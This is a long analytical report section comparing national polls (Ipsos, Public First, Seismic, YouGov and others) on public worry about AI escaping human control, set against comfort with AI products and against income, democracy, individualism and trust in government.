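Pollsters have asked about AI escaping control in more countries than they have asked about extinction. An early example comes from Ipsos Predictions, a survey about what people expect in the coming year. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) describes the 2023 edition, which covered 24,471 adults in 34 countries. On average, 27% thought it likely that a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world that year. The figure was much higher in India, Indonesia and China, and the average had hardly changed since the previous edition.

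"Problems around the world" could mean a runaway trading program that upset stock markets for a week, so the 27% may include people with no concern about catastrophe. It may also leave out people who are very worried about a catastrophe but expect it later, because the question has a one-year limit, like the one in the Ipsos security survey. Many respondents had probably never used a chatbot when they answered, as ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.

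The ranking of countries is more useful than the average, since everyone answered the same question. Many people in China and Indonesia thought a rogue AI was likely, and people in both countries were also among the most enthusiastic about AI products in 2024. If catastrophic concern were the opposite of everyday acceptance, they should have been among the least worried. This is only weak evidence against that theory, because people in these countries might have called almost any event on the list likely.

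Ipsos has since used the 30-country security survey behind Bricker's report to ask about AI defence systems breaking free of human control. Those results can be properly compared with people's comfort with AI.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that around 60% were worried about loss of control, about the same share as in the British government's survey two years earlier. Yet people tended to think a catastrophe unlikely, and they ranked AI as a less important problem than several others, including war, unemployment and climate change.

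In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children worked best. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about those subjects instead. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. If they are right, low expressed worry in a country might partly reflect avoidance of the subject. But the test doesn't demonstrate this, because a message can also fail when people don't believe it.

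Within the five countries in the Seismic survey, better-off people were more optimistic about AI, and people in lower income groups were substantially more concerned about its negative effects. Across countries the pattern is reversed, and people in richer countries tend to be less optimistic and more concerned. Pew and Howell's results show the same reversal for education.

Public First's June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people has the most promising mix of countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios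 in which AI "takes control".

These results are for the whole sample, but answering the title question requires results for each country. GZERO Media does rank countries by everyday acceptance. Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The same ranking for loss of control would show whether Nigerians are unusually unconcerned about that as well. With 15 countries, a correlation between the two attitudes would have to be stronger than about 0.51 to be statistically significant, which is difficult but possible.

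Such a ranking could mislead if people picked their main fears from a list, because the share choosing loss of control would reflect its priority among their fears more than how much they worried about it. Worry about jobs is especially acute in the advanced economies, so Canadians who are afraid for their jobs might pick job losses and leave out loss of control, even if they feared it as much as Nigerians did.

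Public First's two polls have five countries in common, which allows a very small test. In June, the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. In September, Germans were clearly less likely than people in the other four countries to see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Germany was therefore both the least negative about AI and the least inclined to see a serious risk of extinction, as we would expect if catastrophic concern were simply the opposite of everyday acceptance. But this pattern depends entirely on Germany, because the other four countries are close together on extinction. None of the news reports makes this comparison.

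Only three months separate the two polls, which helps because attitudes to AI can change fast. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that net sentiment toward AI in the United States fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. Among Britons aged 18 to 24, it dropped from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Matching the 2023 answers about a rogue AI with comfort scores from 2026 would therefore mix differences between countries with changes over time.

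People also gave AI a higher priority in the Public First poll than in Jain's. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Jain's figure of 6% dates from almost the same time. The gap may partly reflect that Americans are only one of the 15 nations Public First polled, but the larger reason is probably that Jain's voters had two choices and were thinking about politics now, while Public First asked about the next five years. People may well expect AI to become a big problem without wanting to vote on it yet.

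### Near misses

Several larger surveys cover related attitudes but don't measure concern about catastrophic risk. The 2025 Carleton-CIGI-Ipsos survey covered 16 countries, including Kenya, India and South Africa. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Ipsos Global Survey*, report that 51% of people trusted "narrow" AI, systems built for one task such as translation or spam filtering. Trust was lower for "artificial general intelligence" and "super intelligence", which they believe make people think of machines beyond human control.

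That is a reasonable guess about why trust fell, but people may also distrust a product they have never heard of. Someone who says they don't trust superintelligence might expect it to make mistakes, spy on them or belong to a company they dislike. Three quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI in general, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. Support for regulation was also strongest in the Middle East and Africa, so high trust in AI there does not mean people want it unregulated.

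Polls that mention "loss of control" may not mean catastrophic risk. The consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets about their readiness to let AI act for them, and its edition for Australia and New Zealand mentions concern about "loss of control". In a study of consumers, this could easily mean that an AI assistant has booked the wrong flight and the customer can't undo it, rather than that nobody can stop an AI system.

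The World Risk Poll has by far the best coverage. Gallup conducts it for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and the 2019 edition reached about 150,000 people in 142 countries. One question was whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Because of the word "mostly", the answers don't show who is concerned about catastrophe: someone could expect AI to mostly help and still fear a small chance of disaster. The long time span and the many poor countries would otherwise make the poll ideal for this report's question.

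Gallup's question measures the overall effect people expect from AI, which makes it closer to a long-range measure of everyday acceptance than to a measure of concern about catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will cure diseases and make everyone richer, and a 10% chance that it will kill everyone, would answer "mostly help" and be counted as an optimist, although she thinks a catastrophe far more likely than Ana does. A truck driver who expects AI to take his job but finds the idea of a machine takeover silly would answer "mostly harm". The question also asks about the respondent's own country, while human extinction would affect every country.

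Global Dialogues, a project of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, surveys too few people per country to compare countries, whatever questions it asks. Each round gathers views on AI from about a thousand people across 60 or more countries, an average of around 16 per country. If half of 16 people said they feared extinction, the margin of error would be about 24 points in either direction.

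### The missing countries

The polls that name extinction leave out most of the countries that would be most useful. The Politico poll doesn't include South Korea or the Gulf states, which could help separate the effects of wealth, democracy and culture, and it leaves out all of Southeast Asia. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers the same six countries and adds only Western ones: Australia, Denmark and Italy.

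Public First's choice of countries in June was better in this respect, since Singapore is rich but much less democratic than Canada or Germany. China is missing from both Public First polls, though it appears in Ipsos Predictions. Most African countries appear only in the World Risk Poll. Ipsos and Public First usually interview online, so they largely miss people without internet access, who are a large part of the population in Nigeria and India.

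The table sets out what each poll can contribute. Its third column sorts the questions by possibility, likelihood, worry and priority.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Part of concern measured | Countries | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos Predictions, 2023 edition | A rogue AI program causing problems around the world within the year | Likelihood | 34 | Most of Africa |
| Seismic Foundation, June 2025 | Loss of control | Worry | 5 | Everywhere outside Europe and the United States |
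| Ipsos security survey, 2025 | An AI defence system breaking free of human control | Between possibility and likelihood | 30 | Most of Africa |
| Public First, June 2026 | Fears about AI, including loss of control | Worry or priority | 15 | China, the Middle East, Russia, Australia |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI destroying humanity | Between possibility and likelihood | 6 | Everywhere outside North America and Western Europe |
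| Carleton-CIGI-Ipsos, 2025 | Trust in narrow AI and in "super intelligence" | None directly | 16 | Most of Asia and Africa |
| World Risk Poll, 2019 | AI mostly helping or harming the country over 20 years | None directly | 142 | Few |

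## Are countries that like AI products less worried about losing control of AI?

In the Ipsos poll, the widest repeated survey on the subject, people in the countries keenest on AI products worry more about losing control of AI than people elsewhere. Indonesians are the most likely both to like AI products and to call an escaped AI defence system a real threat. Swedes are among the least keen on AI products and are tied with Germans as the least worried. The link is fairly strong across 29 countries, but it depends heavily on Southeast Asia and nearly disappears among countries that are lukewarm or cool towards AI.

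### A yearly question about an escaped defence system

The figures on worry come from the security survey that Ipsos runs each autumn for the Halifax International Security Forum, a defence conference in Canada. Ipsos added the question about AI in 2023, when an average of 60% called the threat real, with 45% in Sweden and 76% in Indonesia (Ipsos, *Attack of the drones*, 2023). Bricker (2024) reported in *World Affairs* that the average was still 60% a year later. It then rose to 62% in 2025 and 66% in 2026. Ipsos (2026) describes the concern as having "risen sharply" and counts it among the fastest-growing fears in the survey.

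The rise between 2024 and 2025 was small but widespread. The figures in Bricker's 2025 report went up in 22 of the 30 countries, fell in seven and stayed the same in Chile. Britain had the largest increase, seven points, but that only reversed a six-point fall the year before.

Most of these national changes are too small to interpret. In 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 500 people in each of 17 countries and about 1,000 in most of the others. It puts the margin of error at 5 points for the smaller samples and 3.5 for the larger ones. A change between two samples of 500 has to be about seven points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between groups of countries are much more reliable, because the errors in individual countries tend to cancel out.

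The level of concern is harder to interpret, since some respondents may have applied the survey's twelve-month limit while others ignored it. Comparisons between countries avoid most of this problem, as long as people in each country read the question in roughly the same way.

### Comfort and concern side by side

The Ipsos AI Monitor (2025) measures comfort with AI products. In March and April 2025, about six months before the security survey, Ipsos asked 23,216 online adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and an average of 56% agreed. Both surveys cover the same 29 countries, plus Switzerland in the AI Monitor and New Zealand in the security survey. They use the same Ipsos online platform, so they should reach similar kinds of people in each country.

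The table compares the countries at the two ends of the comfort ranking. Comfort is the percentage who see more benefits than drawbacks, and concern is the percentage who call an escaped AI defence system a real threat. (Ipsos publishes the country figures but not this comparison. The group averages and the correlations below are calculations from its tables.)

| Most comfortable | Comfort | Concern | Least comfortable | Comfort | Concern |
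|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 85 | 79 | Canada | 40 | 60 |
| Thailand | 78 | 72 | Belgium | 41 | 62 |
| Singapore | 73 | 71 | France | 41 | 56 |
| Malaysia | 70 | 65 | United States | 42 | 64 |
| Mexico | 70 | 64 | Great Britain | 43 | 62 |
| Peru | 69 | 66 | Netherlands | 43 | 58 |
| India | 67 | 57 | Sweden | 43 | 51 |
| South Korea | 67 | 60 | Australia | 47 | 62 |
| Türkiye | 66 | 68 | Hungary | 48 | 58 |
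| South Africa | 64 | 72 | Ireland | 48 | 62 |
| | | | Japan | 48 | 57 |
| **Average** | **70.9** | **67.4** | **Average** | **44.0** | **59.3** |

The right-hand group has eleven countries because Hungary, Ireland and Japan tie for the last two places in a bottom ten. Leaving out any one of them changes the group's average concern by less than 0.3 points.

Average concern is 8.1 points higher in the comfortable countries. Sampling error on a gap between groups of this size is about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Seven of the ten comfortable countries are also more concerned than the United States, the most worried country in the other group.

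The rank correlation across all 29 countries, which compares their order on the two lists and gives tied countries the same rank, is +0.55. The ordinary correlation, *r*, which also accounts for the size of the differences, is +0.68, well above the 0.37 required for statistical significance with 29 countries. On average, a country that is ten points higher on comfort is 3.6 points higher on concern.

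The result doesn't depend on 2025 being an unusual year. Ipsos also prints its comfort figures for 2023 and 2024, and matching them with the security surveys of the same years gives correlations of +0.58 and +0.66. (The 2023 figures for concern come from subtracting the published changes from the 2024 results, so some could be a point out.)

### Where the link is weak

Southeast Asia accounts for much of the pattern. Excluding Indonesia lowers the 2025 correlation from +0.68 to +0.59. Excluding Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia as well lowers it to +0.43, which is only just significant with the remaining 25 countries.

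The eight countries in the middle of the comfort ranking are no more worried than those at the bottom. They are Chile (62% concerned), Colombia (70%), Brazil (62%), Argentina (58%), Italy (54%), Spain (56%), Poland (53%) and Germany (51%). Their average comfort is 55%, eleven points above the least comfortable group's, but their average concern is about 58%, a point below that group's. Across all 19 countries outside the top ten, the correlation between comfort and concern is +0.18. Removing the most extreme cases normally weakens a correlation, but +0.18 is still low enough to suggest that the main contrast is between a group of very keen countries and everyone else.

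Within Europe the link may run the other way, with countries that are more comfortable with AI products being less concerned about losing control of AI. Across the eleven European countries in both surveys, excluding Türkiye, the correlation is −0.36. With so few countries, a correlation would have to be about 0.60 in either direction to be statistically significant, so this one could easily be due to chance. Still, Italy, Spain, Poland and Germany are the European countries most comfortable with AI products, and three of those four have lower concern than any other European country except Sweden.

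English-speaking countries and continental Europe differ in a similar way. Ipsos finds much more nervousness than excitement about AI products in the United States, Britain, Canada, Ireland and Australia. Average comfort is 44% and average concern is 62% in these five countries, compared with 47% and 55% in the nine continental European countries. One could reasonably conclude from Western countries alone that people who dislike AI products also fear losing control of AI.

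Two countries can like AI products equally and still differ in how much they worry about losing control of AI. In both Britain and Sweden, 43% of people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, but 62% of Britons and 51% of Swedes call an escaped AI defence system a real threat.

### Nervousness about products is a poor guide too

Seeing benefits in AI products may be the wrong thing to compare with fear, because people can find a product useful and still be unsettled by it. That unease might carry over to concern about catastrophic risk. Ipsos also asked whether AI products make people nervous, which allows a test of this idea.

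Nervousness about AI products is almost unrelated to concern about an escaped defence system, with a correlation of +0.17 across the same 29 countries. For example, only 43% of Indonesians say AI products make them nervous, well below the average of 53%, but they rank highest for concern about loss of control. Australians are the most nervous, at 67%, but their concern about an escaped system is exactly average. Nervousness and concern go together most clearly in Japan, where just 29% are nervous and concern is also below average, but the Japanese are not very excited about AI products either.

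So a country's worry about losing control of AI is more closely related to how many people see benefits in AI products than to how many find those products unnerving. We would expect the opposite if fear of catastrophe were just a stronger form of everyday unease.

### The United States and India

The straight line that best fits the 29 countries gives the level of concern expected from a country's comfort score. For the United States, it gives about 57%, seven points below the actual 64%. Americans are uneasy about AI products and fairly worried about losing control of AI, as the one-scale theory predicts. If every country were like the United States, or like South Korea, where people like AI products and are slightly less worried than average, the correlation would be negative.

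News coverage may contribute to American concern, since many leading AI companies and the best-known public warnings about AI are American. But that concern has not grown steadily with the coverage. It was 64% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 64% again in 2025, while comfort rose from 37% to 42% over the same period. Americans also call most other dangers real, so their score may reflect a general tendency to see dangers as real.

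India is the exception in the other direction. The line predicts about 66% for India, nine points above the actual 57%, the largest gap for any country. On this evidence, Indians are keen on AI products and have low concern about losing control of AI, yet 65% say the products make them nervous, a share second only to Australia's.

India's concern rose from 63% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, when it fitted the general pattern well, then fell to 57% in 2025. Leaving India out of the 2025 comparison raises the correlation slightly, to +0.71.

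Face-to-face interviews may partly explain the fall in India. According to Ipsos, about 1,800 of the 2,200 Indians in the 2025 security survey spoke to an interviewer in person, while respondents in every other country answered online. People may admit to fewer fears in front of a stranger. That can't explain the fall by itself unless the mix of interviews changed between the two years, but it does make India harder to compare with Indonesia or Thailand. The Indian trend may also be hard to extend. Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2026) explains that the company changed its method in India for another of its regular surveys in 2026 and stopped comparing the results with earlier ones.

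Indian answers also vary with the wording. In 2023 Ipsos asked how worried people were about AI-powered deepfakes, hacking tools, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Between 54% and 56% of Indians were worried about each, compared with 81% to 89% of Indonesians. Yet in the same survey, Indians were slightly more likely than average to call an escaped AI defence system a real threat. Indonesians expressed high levels of concern on every question, despite being the keenest on AI products.

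### What this does to the one-scale theory

Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore came first, joint second and fourth in the concern ranking. They should have been near the bottom if liking AI meant fearing it less and this explained why countries differ. The one-scale theory therefore fails to explain the differences between countries on this question.

In some countries, many people must both like AI products and worry about losing control of AI. If 85% of online Indonesians see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and 79% see a real threat of an AI defence system escaping, at least 64% must believe both (85 + 79 − 100). The same calculation gives minimums of 50% for Thailand and 44% for Singapore. These minimums are approximate because the two percentages come from different samples taken six months apart, but sampling error could not plausibly bring them close to zero.

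A weaker version of the theory could still be true within countries. Indonesians who like AI products could be less worried than Indonesians who don't, just as comfortable people worried less within each of the three invented countries described earlier. The share of Indonesians who both like AI products and are worried could be anywhere from 64% to 79%, and national averages can't show where in that range it lies.

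The positive link also doesn't mean that enthusiasm makes a country worried. If enthusiasm had that effect, concern should have tended to rise in the countries where comfort rose. Between 2024 and 2025, the changes in the two attitudes had a correlation of −0.10 across the 29 countries, which is practically zero. For example, comfort rose by seven points in the Netherlands, Singapore and Malaysia, while concern rose by three points in the Netherlands, rose by five in Singapore and fell by one in Malaysia. The test is weak, because sampling error would hide a modest relationship in changes this small. Still, it suggests that the pattern comes from lasting differences between countries, which could include differences in how readily people call any danger real.

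### A military question, with important countries missing

The question is about a defence system, so it partly measures how people feel about weapons and war. Someone might trust chatbots and still think it reckless to let software control missiles. That person would add to both scores even without having a view on whether a civilian AI system could escape control. The question mentions "a threat to humanity" but not extinction, so a respondent could imagine anything from a malfunctioning drone to the end of the human race.

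The six-country Politico poll on the destruction of humanity partly agrees with the security survey. Germans and Spaniards were the least worried in the Politico poll, according to Loupia, and their concern is also low in the security survey, at 51% and 56%. But although the French were about as likely as Americans to see a risk of AI destroying humanity, they are eight points less likely to call an escaped defence system a real threat. The defence question may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for fear of extinction in some countries but not in others.

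Answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In another 2023 question, Ipsos asked whether AI would become a threat to world peace, help nations get along better or have no effect. On average 41% chose the threat, compared with 53% in Canada and 52% in the United States. Canadians were 12 points above average on this question but one point below average on the escaped defence system in the same survey. When a question sets good effects against bad ones, the answers probably reflect general feelings about AI, including its everyday uses. The positive link between comfort and concern may hold only when people rate a danger by itself.

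The samples also differ between the two groups of countries. Ipsos describes its respondents in twelve countries as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population, and its Indian sample covers only part of the urban population. Nine of the ten most comfortable countries (all but South Korea) have samples of this kind, compared with only one of the eleven least comfortable, Ireland. The table therefore compares relatively urban, educated or affluent Indonesians, Thais and Peruvians with more typical Canadians and Swedes. If such people in poorer countries both like AI more than their compatriots do and have heard more about its dangers, a survey of whole populations would find a weaker link.

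China is the most important missing country, because 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2024, more than in any of the 29 countries here. Including China could weaken the pattern if its respondents were unusually unworried about losing control of AI. If only 45% of them had called an escaped defence system a real threat that year, a lower figure than in any country Ipsos polled, the 2024 correlation would have fallen from +0.66 to +0.44, which is still statistically significant. Such a low figure seems unlikely, since China was among the countries where people were most inclined to expect trouble from a rogue AI program in 2023.

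The limited coverage of Africa is harder to account for. South Africa is the only African country in either survey, and its level of concern is tied for second-highest. One country is not enough to estimate concern in the rest of Africa, including Nigeria, where people were the most positive about AI's effect on society in Public First's poll.

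## Do income, culture and trust predict worry about losing control?

People in richer, more democratic and more individualist countries tend to be less comfortable with AI products, but in the 2025 Ipsos security survey they also worry less about losing control of AI. More people worry in countries where confidence in the government is high, even though such confidence ought to calm them. So income, democracy, individualism and trust all relate to concern in the same direction as to comfort, although some of these links depend on a few Southeast Asian countries.

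The table shows how strongly each predictor correlates with the share of people who called an escaped AI defence system a real threat. A minus sign means people worry less where the predictor is higher. The last column leaves out Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia. The threshold for statistical significance is about 0.36 with 30 countries and 0.39 with 26.

| Predictor | Expected if fear were the reverse of comfort | All 30 countries | Without Southeast Asia |
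|---|---|---|---|
| High national income | More worry | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| Democracy | More worry | −0.57 | −0.52 |
| Individualism | More worry | −0.53 | −0.33 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | More worry | −0.22 | +0.03 |
| Confidence in government response | Less worry | +0.46 | +0.07 |

These correlations were calculated from the published scores below and do not come from Ipsos. Concern and confidence are percentages from Bricker's report. Confidence is the percentage of respondents who were very or somewhat confident that the government could respond effectively if an AI defence system broke free. Income is the World Bank's income class for 2025, and democracy is the 2024 Democracy Index score. The two culture scores are Hofstede's, which run from about 0 to 100.

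| Country | Concern | Income | Democracy | Individualism | Uncertainty avoidance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 79 | Middle | 6.4 | 14 | 48 | 68 |
| South Africa | 72 | Middle | 7.2 | 65 | 49 | 45 |
| Thailand | 72 | Middle | 6.3 | 20 | 64 | 53 |
| Singapore | 71 | High | 6.2 | 20 | 8 | 61 |
| Colombia | 70 | Middle | 6.4 | 13 | 80 | 38 |
| Türkiye | 68 | Middle | 4.3 | 37 | 85 | 44 |
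| Peru | 66 | Middle | 5.7 | 16 | 87 | 31 |
| Malaysia | 65 | Middle | 7.1 | 26 | 36 | 61 |
| Mexico | 64 | Middle | 5.3 | 30 | 82 | 36 |
| United States | 64 | High | 7.9 | 91 | 46 | 47 |
| Australia | 62 | High | 8.9 | 90 | 51 | 46 |
| Belgium | 62 | High | 7.6 | 75 | 94 | 33 |
| Brazil | 62 | Middle | 6.5 | 38 | 76 | 42 |
| Chile | 62 | High | 7.8 | 23 | 86 | 41 |
| Great Britain | 62 | High | 8.3 | 89 | 35 | 40 |
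| Ireland | 62 | High | 9.2 | 70 | 35 | 43 |
| Canada | 60 | High | 8.7 | 80 | 48 | 42 |
| South Korea | 60 | High | 7.8 | 18 | 85 | 55 |
| Argentina | 58 | Middle | 6.5 | 46 | 86 | 33 |
| Hungary | 58 | High | 6.5 | 80 | 82 | 38 |
| Netherlands | 58 | High | 9.0 | 80 | 53 | 46 |
| New Zealand | 58 | High | 9.6 | 79 | 49 | 38 |
| India | 57 | Middle | 7.3 | 48 | 40 | 70 |
| Japan | 57 | High | 8.5 | 46 | 92 | 40 |
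| France | 56 | High | 8.0 | 71 | 86 | 32 |
| Spain | 56 | High | 8.1 | 51 | 86 | 37 |
| Italy | 54 | High | 7.6 | 76 | 75 | 33 |
| Poland | 53 | High | 7.4 | 60 | 93 | 37 |
| Germany | 51 | High | 8.7 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Sweden | 51 | High | 9.4 | 71 | 29 | 43 |

### Income

On average, 67% of people in the eleven middle-income countries called the threat real, compared with 59% in the nineteen high-income ones. The gap is nearly as large without the four Southeast Asian countries (65% compared with 58%), because Colombians, South Africans, Turks and Peruvians are worried too.

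Income itself probably doesn't explain the difference, since worry doesn't fall steadily as countries get richer. India is by far the poorest of the 30 countries, with an income per head of about $2,700 in 2024 according to the World Bank, and Indonesia is next at about $4,900. Yet Indonesians are the most worried, and Indians are less worried than average. Chile, Hungary and Poland are among the poorest of the high-income countries, and their average concern of 58% is about the same as in the rest of that group.

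Singapore and Sweden are both rich, at roughly $90,000 and $57,000 per head, but 71% of Singaporeans call the threat real, compared with 51% of Swedes. The gap was also 20 points in 2024. If greater wealth reduced worry, Singaporeans should be less worried than Swedes.

Singapore is also less democratic and less individualist than Sweden, and its people have more confidence in their government, so this comparison alone can't show which difference matters. South Korea helps a little, because it is rich and scores even lower than Singapore on individualism, but its concern is 60%, close to the average of 58% in the fifteen Western countries. A rich country without an individualist culture can therefore have about the same level of concern as the West. Singapore's politics or something particular to Southeast Asia could explain why Singaporeans worry more.

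### Democracy

The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes 10 of the 30 countries as full democracies. Average concern is 58% in these countries, 63% in the 17 flawed democracies and 66% in the three hybrid regimes (Mexico, Peru and Türkiye). The index accounts for about a third of the variation in concern. Kiss and Rosa-García found that it accounted for 49% of the variation in acceptance of AI in a different set of countries.

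People in less democratic countries are more willing than people in full democracies to call a runaway government weapon a real threat. This fits poorly with the explanation that they accept AI because they defer to authority or avoid criticising a technology their government promotes, since either motive should also make them reluctant to call such a weapon a threat. However, none of the 30 countries is fully authoritarian by the index, so this argument may not hold for China or Saudi Arabia, where people are under more pressure to be careful about what they say.

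Income and democracy are hard to separate as predictors of concern, as they are for comfort, because only Hungary and Singapore combine high income with a democracy score below 7. Hungarians are about as worried as people in other rich countries, but Singaporeans are much more worried, so the two cases give conflicting evidence about whether democracy predicts concern independently of income.

### Individualism

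The link with individualism is the least secure of the three. It weakens from −0.53 across all 30 countries to −0.33 without the Southeast Asian ones, which is not significant. Adjusting for income class in all 30 countries weakens it to −0.27. South Africa's individualism score is also questionable, since Hofstede's respondents there were all white.

The United States (91), Britain (89), the Netherlands (80) and Sweden (71) all score high on individualism, but the worldwide pattern does not hold among them. Americans are 13 points more worried than Swedes, whereas the worldwide pattern would suggest they should be about three points less worried. The gap was 14 points in 2024 and 19 points in the figures Ipsos published for 2023.

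The difference between Britain and the Netherlands is less reliable. The share of people who were worried was four points higher in Britain in 2025, but it was 55% in both countries in 2024. Only Sweden differs clearly from the other three countries.

### Uncertainty avoidance

People in a culture that is uneasy with unknown situations might be expected to fear a technology that could escape control. There is some evidence that they worry more about certain everyday risks of AI. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, matched Hofstede's scores for ten European countries with 7,855 people's answers to the November 2019 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey.

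Respondents chose from a list of things they were concerned AI could lead to, and the researchers used three of these. About 39% chose situations where there is nobody to complain to, which the researchers call a lack of accountability. About 50% chose situations where it is unclear who is responsible, such as an accident with a self-driving car, and 44% chose discrimination. None of these is a catastrophe. If an algorithm rejects someone's loan and she can't find anyone to complain to, the bank can still switch the algorithm off.

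The researchers then used logistic regression, a method for yes/no outcomes, and adjusted for sex, age, education, political views, internet use and the type of national media system. The coefficient for uncertainty avoidance was 0.015 for concern about a lack of accountability and 0.010 for concern about a lack of responsibility, both statistically significant. For concern about discrimination, it was −0.002 and not statistically significant. A coefficient of 0.015 means that an uncertainty avoidance score ten points higher goes with about 16% higher odds of choosing that concern, which would raise a share of 39% to about 43%.

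Even this modest result depends on very few countries. The study groups its ten countries into five pairs by media system and adjusts for these pairs, so the model compares countries only within a pair. Britain and Ireland have the same uncertainty avoidance score, so they contribute nothing to the estimate. The scores of Germany and Austria, and of Denmark and Sweden, differ by only five or six points. Based on a calculation from the published scores and sample sizes, about two thirds of the information comes from comparing Poland (93) with the Czech Republic (74), and most of the rest from comparing France with Italy. Before any adjustment, the correlation between uncertainty avoidance and concern about accountability was only 0.024.

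The results on regulation also fit the theory only partly. People concerned about accountability, responsibility or discrimination were more likely to want government regulation (coefficients of 0.319, 0.326 and 0.736, respectively). But uncertainty avoidance had no significant link with wanting government regulation, and people in countries that scored higher on it were more willing to let the industry regulate itself (0.016).

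Seven of the ten countries are also in the Ipsos survey, and in those seven the correlation between uncertainty avoidance and worry about an escaped defence system is −0.40. With so few countries, that is far from significant, but the theory predicts a positive correlation. Worry is highest in Britain and Ireland, which both score 35 for uncertainty avoidance, and is only 53% in Poland, which has the highest score of the seven. Adding the other 23 countries doesn't support the theory either, as the first table shows.

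### Trust in government

Among the countries with the clearest figures, concern about losing control of AI is higher where more people trust their government to regulate it. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54%, and both countries are near the top for concern. Americans' trust is the lowest in that comparison, at 31%, and their concern is only slightly above average. If people feared losing control because they doubted that anyone would regulate AI, concern should be lower where trust is higher.

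India better fits the idea that higher trust goes with less worry. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 89% of Indians trust their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share it reports, and Indians are less worried than average about an escaped defence system. Pew's figure for Americans is 44%, well above the 31% in Stanford HAI's report, so comparing countries across the two sources would be unwise.

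Ipsos' question about confidence in the government's response measures something slightly different, since someone could think officials are bad at writing rules but good at handling emergencies. It has the advantage of covering all 30 countries. India is the only country where more people are confident in the response (70%) than call the threat real (57%). In Peru, 66% see a real threat and only 31% are confident.

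The positive country-level correlation between confidence in government and worry about losing control comes almost entirely from four Southeast Asian countries, where both are high. Without them, it drops from +0.46 to +0.07. Both questions also come from the same survey, so a habit of giving positive answers could have produced part of the original correlation.

Trust may also matter little for what people want done about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, but trust in government made no difference.

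The same study suggests that worry about an escaped system doesn't reliably predict how much a public wants safety. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals, some prioritising safety and others innovation. Germans, Britons and Americans preferred safety most strongly. South Africans preferred it less strongly, although 72% of them called an escaped defence system a real threat, compared with 51% of Germans. Perhaps South Africans see more to gain from innovation, or perhaps people can call a threat real without wanting much done about it.

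None of these studies models everyday acceptance and catastrophic concern together, so none can show whether income or culture affects the two attitudes differently. Kiss and Rosa-García's regressions leave out catastrophic risk, and Wilczek and colleagues cover only everyday risks. Lundgren and Tallberg use the perceived risk of AI in general to explain support for regulation.

### English-speaking countries and continental Europe

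Surveys other than Ipsos's also find that people in English-speaking countries like AI less than continental Europeans do. In YouGov's August 2025 survey of nine Western countries, 25–28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain and 42% in Denmark. The contrast was sharpest on job security, where the net score for AI's effect so far (positive minus negative views) was −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain.

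In the 2025 Ipsos security survey, people in each of these four English-speaking countries were also more worried about an escaped defence system than people in France, Germany, Italy or Spain. The gap between the group averages was eight points. A year earlier it was four points, and the French were more worried than the British and Canadians, so the split is real but not very stable.

YouGov also asked about the most likely causes of human extinction. Between 9% and 16% of people in each country included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. The highest and lowest countries were seven points apart on AI as a cause of extinction, compared with at least 21 points on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But the highest extinction figure was nearly twice the lowest, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the split over AI's everyday effects largely disappears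 when people think about extinction.

The question's format also limits what the answers can show. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an American survey from the same month, gives the wording, which let respondents pick up to three likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to wipe out humanity but considers those three likelier would leave AI out. This is how AI can rank so low even though more than half of respondents in Politico's six countries saw at least a moderate risk of it destroying humanity.

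A survey of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries by the polling company Mandate found a similar divide over AI's effects on society. According to an opinion article in Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said these effects were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Political views don't explain the difference. As many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, but positive and neutral answers were the most common among progressives in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

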